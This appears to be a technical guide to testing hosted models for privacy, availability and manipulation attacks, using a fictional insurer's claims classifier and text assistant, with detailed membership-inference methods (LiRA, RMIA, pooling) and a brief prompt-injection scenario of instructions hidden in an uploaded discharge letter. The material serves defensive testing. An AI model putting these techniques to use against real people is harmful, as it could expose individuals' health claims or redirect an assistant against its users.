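# Testing models behind public query interfaces for privacy, availability and manipulation attacks

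## What a query interface exposes and how to set the scope of a test

A hosted model is a machine-learning model that an organisation runs on its own or rented computers and lets other people use over a network. Users send it inputs through a web page or an application programming interface (API, a documented way for one program to send requests to another) and receive its outputs, such as a decision on an insurance claim or an answer to a question. They have no access to the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that training adjusts. Security researchers call this limited form of access query access.

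Even the limited access that a query interface gives is enough for several kinds of attack. A user can try to learn about the people whose records were in the training data. A user can also send inputs that take so much computation that the service slows down or becomes expensive to run, or look for inputs that make the model decide wrongly in the user's favour. Testing an interface means trying these attacks within agreed limits and measuring how well they work.

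A fictional health insurer has two hosted models. One is a claims classifier, which the insurer trained on 40,000 past claims to assign each claim to one of a fixed set of classes. For each new claim, it returns a label, either "pay" or "refer" (to a human examiner), and a score, a number indicating the model's confidence in a class. Policyholders and clinics can see both by typing a claim into a pre-check page. The other is a text assistant that answers policyholders' questions and summarises documents they upload. The insurer licensed the underlying language model from an outside provider and fine-tuned it on 12,000 customer letters.

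Fine-tuning is a second, smaller round of training. The provider pre-trained the model on a vast amount of general text, and the insurer then trained it further on its letters to suit its own business. The insurer holds only the letters, so it can check suspicious output against them but not against the provider's text. If the assistant produces a stranger's address from that text, the insurer may have no way to tell whether the address is real.

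### The NIST vocabulary

The most widely usable terms come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines query access as the capability to send queries to a trained model and obtain predictions or generated output. It sorts attacks by what the attacker wants to achieve.

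- An **availability breakdown** disrupts the ability of other users or processes to get timely and reliable access to the system's outputs or functions.
- An **integrity violation** forces the system to perform badly at its intended task and to produce outputs that serve the attacker's objective.
- A **privacy compromise** gives the attacker unauthorised access to restricted or proprietary information in the system. This includes its training data, its parameters and architecture, and any sensitive material it consults while running, such as a store of documents.

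The last definition is wider than ordinary usage. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that the traditional cybersecurity term is "confidentiality", and that their field has come to use "privacy" both for leaks about people and for theft of the model. Their scheme therefore counts copying a model through its interface, which they call model extraction, as a privacy attack even if no person's data comes out. From here on, privacy means people's data, and extraction means recovering training data from a model's outputs. The insurer's scope should still include model copying, because Vassilev and colleagues describe it as often a step towards other attacks. Somebody with a good copy can study it at leisure instead of guessing how the original works.

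The taxonomy lists attacks on predictive systems, such as the classifier, separately from attacks on generative ones, such as the assistant. For predictive systems, availability attacks include energy-latency attacks, which use inputs designed to make a model use unusual amounts of computation or time. Integrity attacks include evasion, in which an attacker submits adversarial examples, or inputs altered (often slightly) so that the model decides wrongly. Privacy attacks include membership inference, which means deciding whether a given record was in the training data, and attempts to reconstruct records or infer general properties of the data.

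The generative list also includes membership inference, but prompt injection dominates it and appears under every objective. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them instead of doing its task. The privacy entries on this list extend well beyond training data to leaks from other users' interactions and to the resources connected to the model. The list also adds misuse as an objective, for attacks that bypass restrictions on what a system may produce.

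Using either list as a checklist would be a mistake. The generative index has no entry for energy-latency attacks, although its accompanying diagram shows "increased computation" under availability. A tester who worked from the index alone would check the classifier for queries that require excessive computation but skip the assistant. The assistant is probably more exposed, because its answers vary in length, while the classifier does roughly the same amount of computation on every claim.

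Query access is also only one of the capabilities in the taxonomy. Data poisoning requires control over some of the training data, and the insurer's customers have a little of that, because they wrote the letters. Another capability, resource control, is the ability to alter a document that the model will later read. A clinic could use it to attack the assistant without sending a query, by hiding instructions in a discharge letter that the patient uploads without knowing they are there.

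### What comes back, and whom it helps

The less an interface returns, the harder most attacks become. The following table sets out the usual outputs.

| Output | What it contains | What it helps an attacker do |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The chosen class, such as "refer" | Search for an altered input that gets a different label; attempt membership inference with weak evidence |
| Score | Confidence in the class, such as 0.93 | Run the same search with fewer queries; attempt membership inference with better evidence |
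| Token probabilities | The probability the model gave to each piece of text | Detect memorisation, the storage of specific training examples in the parameters |
| Generated text | The answer itself | Recover training data or private documents; see whether planted instructions worked |
| Response time | The delay before and during the answer | Find costly inputs; look for signs that the service has handled a similar request before |
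| Billed usage | Units of text processed, or the charge for them | Estimate the cost of each input, with less noise than timing gives |

An interface that returns scores helps an attacker more than one that returns only labels. Suppose a clinic submits an inflated bill and gets "refer" with a score of 0.93. If it rewords one field and the score drops to 0.91, the clinic knows that the rewording helped, so it can keep that change and try another. With labels alone, both versions get "refer", and the clinic learns almost nothing until a version gets "pay". Hiding the score therefore makes the attacker use more queries, but the attack is still possible. Privacy attacks also remain possible, and Vassilev and colleagues cite membership inference attacks that need only the predicted labels.

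Token probabilities are the equivalent for language models. A token is a unit of text, such as a word or part of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one. Some interfaces return these probabilities, sometimes even for text that the user supplied. Suppose a tester wants to know whether the assistant has memorised a six-digit policy number from one of the letters, and that each digit is one token, for simplicity. A model with no information would give each correct digit a probability of about 0.1, and the whole number 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If the interface shows 0.5 for each digit, the whole number has a probability of 0.5⁶, or 1 in 64, which is more than 15,000 times the chance level. The tester can calculate this from a single response. A tester who sees only generated text would need to ask about 64 times, on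 average, to see the number once.

Response time is a side channel, a way to infer something secret from how a program runs rather than from what it returns. Many tests overlook it because no documentation lists it as an output. Every networked service exposes it, though a noisy connection can make it harder to measure precisely.

"Query access" therefore covers a range. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues say that it varies with how much the system returns (one answer or several, with or without probabilities) and how much control the user has over generation. The user might control the temperature, which governs how often the software picks less likely tokens, or a bias that makes specified tokens more or less likely. In the insurer's case, the provider's API gives the insurer token probabilities and a temperature setting, but the insurer's chat page passes neither on to customers.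 Testing through the API is a sensible way to look for problems, but it gives engineers more power than any policyholder has. A test through the chat page, however, gives little evidence of what a broker could do if the insurer opened the API to brokers next year.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker's knowledge of a model is distinct from their access to it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can query the model but has little or no knowledge of its internals. Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks the most practical, because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the architecture. Few outsiders know this much, and the main reason to analyse white-box attacks is to see how the system performs in the worst case.

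Grey-box covers everything in between, and most real attackers against the insurer would belong here. The taxonomy's examples include an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, and one who holds data with the same distribution as the training data. A chain of clinics with several thousand past claims fits the second description quite well. It could train its own model on those claims and use it to study how the insurer's classifier probably behaves, an approach that a tester who assumes a pure black box would miss.

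The scope of a test should cover the attacker's knowledge of the defences separately. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs knowing what defence is in place. Say the insurer limits each account to 200 pre-checks a day. A tester who sends 5,000 queries from one account gets cut off after 200 and reports that the limit works. An adaptive tester notes that the limit applies per account, so 25 accounts could send the 5,000 queries in a day, or one account could send them in 25 days. The limit means the attack needs more accounts or more time, and the useful finding is how much more.

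The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classes adaptive attacks as white-box because the attacker knows which mitigations are in place. For testing an interface, it seems better to grant the attacker knowledge of the defence but only query access to the model. Defences tend to become known through documentation, former staff or trial and error. Vassilev and colleagues also point out that most mitigations in this field have only appeared to work in practice and come with no proof. A test by someone who doesn't know the defence adds very little to that evidence.

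### How to read the numbers

Many of the privacy tests sort cases into two groups, such as claims that were in the training data and claims that were not. The true positive rate is the share of cases in the first group that a test flags. The false positive rate is the share of cases in the second group that it wrongly flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a test that flagged every case would have a true positive rate of 100%.

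A given false positive rate is a bigger problem when real cases are rarer. If an attacker has the claims of 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training data, a test with a true positive rate of 10% correctly flags 10 people. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 99 of the other 9,900, so fewer than one flag in ten is correct and the attacker has learned little about anyone. At 0.1%, it wrongly flags about 10 people, so about half of the flags are correct.

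Most tests give each case a score, and the tester chooses the threshold above which to flag a case. A lower threshold flags more of both the real cases and the others. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is the AUC. The AUC is also the chance that the test ranks a random real case above a random other case. If three training claims score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three other claims score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the training claim ranks higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

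AUC is an average over all cases, so it can hide the people whose privacy a tester should worry about. Suppose a test picks out 10% of the training claims with no false alarms and ranks the remaining 90% at random. Its AUC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. An attacker could use this test to identify 4,000 of the insurer's claims with certainty, but a reader who saw only the AUC would probably call it barely better than a coin toss. A privacy result should therefore state the true positive rate at a low, fixed false positive rate, with AUC as a supplement.

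The other kinds of test have simpler measures. Manipulation tests measure the share of attempts that succeed within a set number of queries. Tests of computationally heavy inputs measure the amplification factor, which is the computation an attack query uses divided by the computation an ordinary query uses.

### Writing the scope

To set the scope, the tester should first list the interface's outputs, using the raw responses rather than what appears on the screen. A web page may display only "refer" while the raw response includes a score to six decimal places.

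The next step is to specify the attacker and the harm, because "a malicious user" is too vague to test. One attacker might be an employer who knows the details of an employee's treatment and wants to find out whether the employee claimed for it with this insurer. Another might be a clinic that wants its inflated bills paid without an examiner looking at them. The two have different knowledge and resources, and a defence that stops one may do nothing to stop the other.

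The budget sets how many queries the attacker may send, how much money they may spend and how many accounts they may open. All three belong in the scope, because a cap on queries per account limits the total only if the number of accounts is also limited. In discussing model copying, Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get round query limits and the detection of suspicious queries. It also helps to separate the attacker's budget from the tester's. The employer cares about one record and may need ten queries, but a tester estimating how often the employer would succeed has to repeat the attack on thousands of records, preferably on a copy of the model that live customers don't use.

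Last, the insurer writes down the pass mark before anyone runs a test, because it is too easy to find a flattering measure afterwards, as the AUC of 0.55 shows. No outside authority sets the pass mark. The NIST taxonomy explicitly makes no recommendation on how much risk is tolerable, because that depends on the use, so the insurer has to choose a number and justify it.

A completed page for the two models might look like this. All the figures are invented.

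| | Claims classifier | Text assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs to users | Label, score to two decimals, response time | Generated text, response time |
| Attackers and harms | Employer who wants to know whether a person made a claim; clinic that wants inflated bills paid; vandal who wants to slow the service | Stranger who wants details from customers' letters; clinic that plants instructions in a document; vandal who wants to run up the bill |
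| Knowledge | Form fields, 5,000 similar claims, all defences | General style of the letters, all defences |
| Attack budget | 10 queries per person for privacy; 1,000 per claim for manipulation; 5 accounts; €1,000 | 100,000 questions; 20 accounts; €2,000 |
| Test sample | 10,000 training claims and 10,000 that the insurer kept out of training; 500 inflated claims labelled "refer" | 12,000 letters; 200 documents with planted instructions |
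| Privacy pass mark | True positive rate of at most 0.5% at a false positive rate of 0.1% | No answer with a personal detail traceable to one letter |
| Availability pass mark | Amplification factor of at most 2 | Amplification factor of at most 10; other users' median wait under 4 seconds during the attack |
| Manipulation pass mark | At most 5 of the 500 claims change to "pay" with the treatment and amount unaltered | Planted instructions change at most 2 of the 200 summaries |
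| Outside the test | Model copying, poisoned training data, break-ins to the servers | The same, and misuse of the assistant for forbidden content |

Some of these marks are less strict than they look. The classifier can meet its privacy mark even if the attacker correctly flags 50 of the 10,000 training claims, where guessing at the same false positive rate would flag 10. The strength of the assistant's zero-leak mark depends on the budget. If a tester sees no leak in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the true leak rate is roughly 3/*n*, or 3 in 100,000 for 100,000 questions. An assistant that answers 10,000 questions a day could pass that test and still leak about twice a week. The limit also applies only to the kinds of questions the tester asked, so it doesn't cover an attacker who thinks of a more effective kind.

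### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

Some organisations will also have a legal reason to run such tests. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires "high-risk" systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to AI-specific attacks, including adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks, and the poisoning of data and models.

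The Article sets no error rate, query budget or pass mark. It tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and requires solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". It doesn't mention queries that take a lot of computation. But Nolte et al. argue in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Article requires resilience against disruptions of performance, which would seem to include attacks that slow the service.

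The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and changed the date from which Article 15 applies, but not its wording. The Article now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The Commission may limit the requirement for these products where those safety laws already protect people equally well. Systems in service before the relevant date come under the rules only if their designs change significantly afterwards, except for systems meant for public authorities, which have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

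The insurer's classifier may fall outside these rules. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. According to the law firm William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, the Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 put systems used solely for claims management outside the high-risk class. But under the same draft, a system with a broad purpose that includes one high-risk use is high-risk as a whole. If an insurer also designed its claims classifier to help set health premiums, the entire system would fall under Article 15.

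## Testing whether a record can be shown to have been in the training data

A record's presence in a training set can be sensitive even if nobody can extract the record from the model. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, give the example of a medical study. If every participant has the disease under study, showing that a person took part also shows that the person has the disease. The attacker starts with all or most of the person's record and learns one further fact.

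The harm from revealing membership depends on what the people in the training data have in common. The insurer's classifier covers all kinds of claims, so membership shows only that a person claimed for a certain treatment with this insurer. The employer in the scope would like to know that but has no right to. If the insurer trained a separate classifier on cancer claims alone, the same result would disclose a cancer diagnosis. A tester should therefore write down what membership would reveal before measuring how well anyone can infer it.

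A model can reveal information about a person whether or not their record was in the training data. If the classifier has learned from thousands of claims that a certain drug is associated with a certain disease, an outsider can use that association to make inferences about anyone who takes the drug, including people who have never dealt with the insurer. Membership inference measures only the disclosure that depends on the person's own record.

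### The membership game

Researchers define a successful attack through a game between a challenger and an attacker. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the challenger draws a training set from a population of records and trains the target model on it. The challenger then picks either a member (a record from the training set) or a non-member (a record from outside it). The attacker receives this record, query access to the model, and some resources, such as computing power and other records from the same population. The attacker guesses whether the record is a member, and succeeds by being right more often than chance.

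The insurer can run this game easily because it knows which claims it used for training. It shuffles 10,000 training claims together with the 10,000 it held out, then scores the tester's guesses. The insurer must have chosen the held-out claims at random, before training, from the same pool as the training claims. Otherwise a tester might tell the groups apart by reading the claims, without learning anything from the model.

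### From shadow models to LiRA

Shokri and colleagues started this line of work in 2017, according to the history in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026). An attacker who can't see the target's training set can still train similar models on known data. Shokri and colleagues trained several of these "shadow models" to mimic the target and recorded their outputs on members (records in their training sets) and non-members. They then trained a second classifier on those outputs to distinguish members from non-members. Later papers mostly call shadow models "reference models".

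In 2018 Yeom and colleagues proposed a much simpler attack that needs no extra models. Training lowers a model's loss, a measure of its error, on the training records. For a classifier, the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class, so a probability of 0.98 means a loss of 0.02 and a probability of 0.6 means a loss of 0.51. The attack flags a record as training data if its loss is below a threshold. It takes one query per record and almost no computing.

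A loss threshold produces many false alarms on easy records because it doesn't account for how hard each record is to predict. Any competent model would assign a probability of 0.98 to "pay" for a routine dental check-up, whether or not it had trained on that claim. For an unusual infusion, a model might assign 0.98 only because it had trained on the claim, but the threshold treats the two claims alike.

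*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini et al., 2021) introduced the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which tests whether a record was in the training data. For each record separately, it compares how models behave when they are trained on that record with how they behave when they are not.

1. The attacker trains many reference models on random samples from the same population, so that some train on the record and others don't.
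2. The attacker queries every reference model with the record and notes the confidence *p* in the correct class.
3. The attacker converts each confidence to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Confidences bunch together just below 1, and the conversion spreads them into something close to a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve.
4. The attacker fits one Gaussian to the results from models that trained on the record, and another to the results from models that didn't.
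5. The attacker queries the target once, converts its confidence in the same way, and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second. If this likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold, the attacker flags the record as a member.

Take the infusion claim, with invented figures. Reference models that trained on it give log-odds that average 4, with a standard deviation of 1. Those that didn't average 1.5, also with a standard deviation of 1. The insurer's classifier returns a confidence of 0.98, so the log-odds are ln(0.98/0.02) = ln 49 = 3.89. The likelihood ratio is then

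exp(−(3.89 − 4)²/2) ÷ exp(−(3.89 − 1.5)²/2) ≈ 0.994 ÷ 0.057 ≈ 17.

A confidence of 0.98 is about 17 times as likely if the classifier was trained on this claim as if it wasn't. For the dental check-up, the two curves might centre on 4 and 3.8. The same confidence would then give a ratio of almost exactly 1, which is almost no evidence either way.

A likelihood ratio of 17 still doesn't justify accusing anyone. If only one in a hundred of the claims the employer might ask about was in the training data, the odds before the query were 1 to 99. The query raises them to 17 to 99, a probability of about 15%. To hold the false positive rate on the infusion claim to 0.1%, the employer would have to require log-odds of at least 4.59, or a confidence of 0.99, where the ratio is about 100. A classifier that had trained on the claim would reach that level only 28% of the time.

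The insurer's page also rounds the score to two decimals. A displayed 0.98 could be anything from 0.975 to 0.985, which puts the ratio between about 10 and about 36. Rounding therefore makes the evidence less precise but doesn't remove it. It matters most for very confident answers, because a displayed 1.00 could mean log-odds of 5.3 or of 15. A tester should run LiRA on the rounded scores, which the employer sees, and again on the unrounded ones if the raw response contains them.

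Training reference models on the record being tested requires new models for each new person. Jebreel and Sánchez describe an "offline" variant that takes less computation because it uses only models that never saw the record. It measures how unlikely the target's confidence would be if the target hadn't seen the record. A model that never saw the infusion claim would produce log-odds of 3.89 or more about 0.8% of the time, so the test flags the claim at a false positive rate of 1%, but not at 0.1%.

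The insurer's own tester can avoid most of this expense by using one batch of reference models for every claim. The tester could train 128 models, each on a random 40,000 of the 50,000 claims in the two piles, so that each claim would be in the training sets of about 102 models and missing from the other 26. That is also enough models to estimate a separate standard deviation for each claim. Jebreel and Sánchez note that separate estimates give stronger results with about 64 or more models, while a single estimate for all claims is more stable with fewer. These reference models would be closer to the target than any the employer could build from 5,000 similar claims, so the test would give a cautious upper estimate of what the employer could do with this attack.

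### Attacks with fewer models or less output

RMIA (Robust Membership Inference Attack), which Zarifzadeh and colleagues published in 2024, needs fewer reference models. It divides the target's result on a record by the reference models' average result, then does the same for a large set of comparison records. If the target gives the infusion claim 0.98 and the reference models average 0.80, the claim's ratio is 1.23. A comparison claim with 0.90 from the target and an average of 0.88 from the reference models has a ratio of 1.02. The infusion claim's ratio is about 1.2 times as large, so it passes this comparison if the attacker requires a ratio at least 1.1 times as large. The claim's final score is the share of comparisons it passes.

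RMIA and LiRA both use reference models to allow for a record's difficulty, and which attack works better depends on how many of these models the tester can train. Hayes and colleagues compared the two on a small language model. With four reference models that had trained on each record and four that hadn't, RMIA had an AUC of 0.643 and LiRA 0.594. With 64 of each, LiRA did better, at 0.678 to RMIA's 0.658. RMIA also has trouble at very low false positive rates, because its score can change only in steps of one comparison. To operate at a rate of 0.1%, it needs about 1,000 comparison records. The employer's 5,000 similar claims would be enough.

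If the interface returns only labels, an attacker can send many slightly altered copies of a record and count how many get the same label as the original. Training on a record tends to push the model's decision boundary away from it, so altering a record that was in the training data should change its label less often. Rahimian, Orekondy and Fritz (2021), in *Differential Privacy Defenses and Sampling Attacks for Membership Inference*, reported a high success rate for an attack that used only the predicted label.

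Carlini and colleagues nevertheless left open whether label-only attacks work at low false positive rates. They might not work with the employer's budget of ten queries per person, which gives only a count from 0 to 10 of how often the label stays the same. If more than 0.1% of non-members keep their label all ten times, no threshold on that count can flag anyone at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Removing scores from the page would therefore probably make this employer's attack much less effective, though an attacker with thousands of queries per person would get a much finer measure.

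### How often an accusation is right

The usual summary figures don't reliably show which of these attacks is dangerous. Carlini and colleagues found that the loss attack of Yeom and colleagues guessed correctly 59.5% of the time but failed completely at low false positive rates. An older attack guessed correctly only 53.5% of the time but did better at those rates. LiRA succeeded about ten times as often as earlier methods at low false positive rates. These rates matter because an employer, for example, acts on individual names and needs the few flags they get to be correct.

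The share of flags that are correct is called precision. If *b* is the share of members among the candidates, *T* the true positive rate and *F* the false positive rate,

precision = *bT* / (*bT* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

The following table applies the formula to an attack with a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, run on 100,000 candidates.

| Members among candidates | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
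|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2,500 | 50 | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 500 | 90 | 85% |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 100 | 5% |

Most published evaluations use equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the first row. Jebreel and Sánchez argue that members are usually a small part of the population, and they re-tested LiRA on image and purchase data with members at 10% or less. They also trained the target models as a careful developer would, using standard techniques against overfitting (fitting the training records much better than new ones), and did not let the attacker tune the threshold on the target's own training records. Precision often fell substantially from near-perfect levels. They conclude that earlier work overstated the threat.

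That conclusion holds for an attacker who searches a large population without knowing anything about the people in it. It is weaker for an attacker with prior knowledge, because *b* is then the probability of membership that the attacker already assigns to a particular person. Suppose the insurer's classifier only just meets its pass mark, with a true positive rate of 0.5% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If an employer picks names at random from a population with one member in a hundred, one flag in twenty would be correct. That rises to five in six for an employer who has seen a colleague's hospital bracelet and thinks a claim is as likely as not. The insurer should check whether its pass mark is strict enough to protect against the second employer.

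Jebreel and Sánchez also propose a warning sign that takes little computation and doesn't require running an attack, the ratio of the model's average loss on new records to its average loss on training records. In their experiments, this ratio was strongly related to LiRA's success. The insurer could compute it after every retraining and order a full test if it rises. A classifier with a ratio close to 1 should still get the full test, because the model could have memorised a few hundred of 40,000 claims without much effect on the average loss.

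### What went wrong with early tests on language models

A language model's loss on a passage is the average negative log-probability it gave the passage's tokens. Reference models are much harder to train for a language model than for a claims classifier, since even one can cost as much as the target did. Most researchers therefore tried attacks that query only the target. Some used the loss alone, while others compared it with how much a compression program could shrink the text, or looked only at the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities.

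Several papers reported AUCs of about 0.8 with such methods, as Hayes and colleagues recount. The exact training data was unknown, so these papers treated text from before a model's training cut-off as member text and text from after it as non-member text. But old and new texts differ in many ways unrelated to membership, such as the events and products they mention. The insurer would make the same mistake if it compared training claims from 2025 with new claims from 2026 and treatment prices had gone up in January, because anyone could tell the two groups apart by price.

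In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues ran five attacks on models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters trained on the Pile, a public text collection. The AUC was mostly close to 0.5, the level of random guessing. They found that some of the strong results reported by others came from differences between the member and non-member texts, often in their dates. They gave two reasons why the attacks failed. The models had trained on an enormous amount of text roughly once, which leaves little trace of any one passage. Members and non-members are also hard to tell apart in ordinary language, since a passage left out of the training data may share whole sentences with one that was included.

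Das and colleagues then tested "blind" classifiers, which never queried the model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports that these classifiers did better than the best reported attacks on several of the published benchmarks. It is therefore unclear what those benchmarks measured.

A fair comparison is possible if the developer has published both the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a checkpoint from partway through training and treats the data the model had processed by then as members and the data it had not yet processed as non-members. Both sets come from the same distribution. The insurer could use this design for its assistant if it shuffled its letters before fine-tuning and saved a checkpoint partway through.

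### What a strong attack achieves on a language model

The near-chance results might mean that language models leak little about membership, or that the attacks were too weak to detect the leakage. To find out which, Hayes and colleagues ran the strong attack despite the computation it required. They trained over 4,000 reference models with the GPT-2 architecture, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on passages from a collection of web text. Each model trained on a random half of a fixed pool, so every passage was a member for about half of the models, and attacks could not use dates to tell members from non-members. Most of the attacks used 128 reference models. Increasing the number that had trained on each passage from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

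The researchers first attacked models trained in a typical way, with one pass through the data (one epoch) and about 20 tokens of text per parameter.

| Parameters in the target | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The strong attack beats guessing, but its AUC never reached 0.7. Its success showed no steady trend with model size, probably because larger models also got more data in this experiment. When Hayes and colleagues trained models of every size on the same 8.3 million passages, the true positive rate rose with size. The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much a model leaks.

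Training on the same records more than once makes a clearer difference. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model for one pass over a full dataset, and their membership inference attack reached an AUC of 0.620. They then trained the same design for two passes over half of that dataset, which kept the total amount of training the same. The AUC was 0.628 after the first pass and 0.744 after the second. For a 140-million-parameter model, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. However, the second pass brought no significant gain in the true positive rate at the low false positive rates where a claim that a record was in the training data would be credible.

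Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the attack gives consistent answers about the same passage. They trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same 500,000 or so passages, changing only their order, and attacked every copy with the same set of reference models. The AUC was stable at 0.752 ± 0.007, but decisions on individual passages varied greatly. At a false positive rate of 2%, the verdicts on about 18% of the members were statistically indistinguishable from coin tosses, with the attack calling them members in about half of the copies. Even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% of the correct flags were on passages of this kind. They conclude that a correct verdict on such a passage does not show that the attack can reliably tell whether it was in the training data.

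This seems right as a warning to testers, but it doesn't show that the deployed model is safe. An attacker queries only one copy, and the passage may have left a stronger trace in that copy than in the others. Hayes and colleagues found that passages tend to be easier to detect if the model saw them late in training, and the training order changed between copies. It would be sensible for the insurer to retrain its classifier several times and report how often each claim gets flagged. A list of "vulnerable claims" from a single run would change with the next retraining, and protecting only the people on it would miss others.

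Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the passages most exposed to LiRA and those that an attacker could extract as text. A model that does well on a membership test therefore still needs an extraction test.

All of these models were trained from scratch on general text, whereas the insurer fine-tuned an existing model on only 12,000 letters to make its assistant. An attacker who can also query the original model has a good reference, since the two models differ only in the training on those letters. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) measured how much such a reference helps against fine-tuned diffusion language models, which fill in many hidden tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. The attack's average AUCs on two models were 0.902 and 0.942 with the original model as the reference, and 0.609 and 0.638 without it. The insurer's assistant probably writes from left to right,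 as is more common, so these numbers may not carry over, but a tester who leaves out the original model is likely to underestimate the leak badly.

These attacks all need the probabilities the model gives to a chosen passage, so policyholders can't run them through the chat page. If the provider's API returns probabilities for text the user supplies, the insurer can run the attacks there, and should do so before giving brokers access.

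### When pooling many passages works

A single document usually leaves too faint a trace to detect, but Puerto and colleagues argued in 2025 that membership tests on language models can succeed if they pool many passages. Banaei and colleagues have since measured how many passages it takes. They used OLMo 2 1B, a model with one billion parameters whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and their exact order. They repeated a late stage of its training, covering 50 billion tokens, and replaced the data at about 0.2% of the positions with their own documents. These documents came from 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty, with one document from each pair chosen at random for inclusion. The model from the Institute's own run, trained on the same data at all other positions, served as the comparison.

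The main results concern 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model and were included in training once. Training on a document raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average, compared with its partner, but the variation between documents was much larger. Using the partner as the reference, the attack had an AUC of 0.767 but flagged only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. If one candidate in a hundred were a member, fewer than 4% of the flagged documents would be members.

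Banaei and colleagues first used one threshold for scientific papers, encyclopedia pages and forum posts. Setting a separate threshold for each source greatly increased the share of members flagged, to 16.5%, and adjusting for how predictable each token was raised it to 31.4%. These figures are exploratory because they chose both refinements after carrying out their original plan. The insurer's tester should still try separate thresholds for dental, hospital and pharmacy claims, as an attacker would.

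Pooling works because adding documents doesn't change the average trace, but it shrinks the random variation in that average with the square root of the number of documents. Averaging 20 documents cuts the variation by a factor of about 4.5. In the experiment, pooling 20 documents raised the AUC from 0.767 to 0.990. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been in the training data, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

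No real attacker has the twin, but a substitute can come close. The test needed 14 pairs with a model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the published checkpoint from before this stage of training, which anyone can download. All three results depend on the tester also having similar documents that certainly weren't in the training data. People who suspect a developer of using their work often have no such documents.

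Copyright holders are the usual example of people with a collection to test, but one person's records can also form a collection. A policyholder with a chronic illness may have written 20 letters to the insurer, all of which went into fine-tuning. An attacker with copies could pool them and learn with fair confidence whether they were in the training data, even if no single letter would show it. Repeated exposure also makes detection easier. Banaei and colleagues trained on some papers up to 32 times, and at a false positive rate of 1% the attack began to catch most of them somewhere between four and eight exposures. If the insurer fine-tuned on its letters for five passes, results for text that a model has seen once would understate the risk. The insurer should count people as well as letters, and test the people with the most letters separately.

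### Signs of an invalid test

A reviewer can often tell from the write-up that a membership result means little, whether it is alarming or comforting. The signs below are worth checking before the AUC.

- A blind classifier can separate the two groups. The tester should train one on the records alone, without any output from the model. If its AUC is well above 0.5, the groups differ in some way besides membership, and the attack's result is uninterpretable until the tester draws them again.

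- The non-members include near-copies of members. A monthly prescription claim in the held-back pile may match one in the training data in everything but the date, so the attack flags it for good reason and the tester records a false alarm. Banaei and colleagues searched the model's entire training data for shared runs of 40 words or more and removed 156 candidate documents.

- The tester attributes a general shift to membership. In the OLMo experiment, scientific papers that nobody had inserted also became more probable than under the twin, because other papers had gone in. This shift was larger than the effect of inserting a paper itself. A tester who looked only at the difference between the two models would have called untouched papers members.

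- The threshold comes from the target's own training records. An outside attacker doesn't have those labels. Jebreel and Sánchez found that thresholds from reference models often miss the intended false positive rate, so the write-up should give the rate that the attacker would actually get.

- There are too few non-members for the rate. *On Reliability of Efficient Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that true positive rates at low false positive rates take many observations to estimate. With the insurer's 10,000 held-back claims, a rate of 0.1% rests on ten false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. A figure for 0.01% would rest on one.

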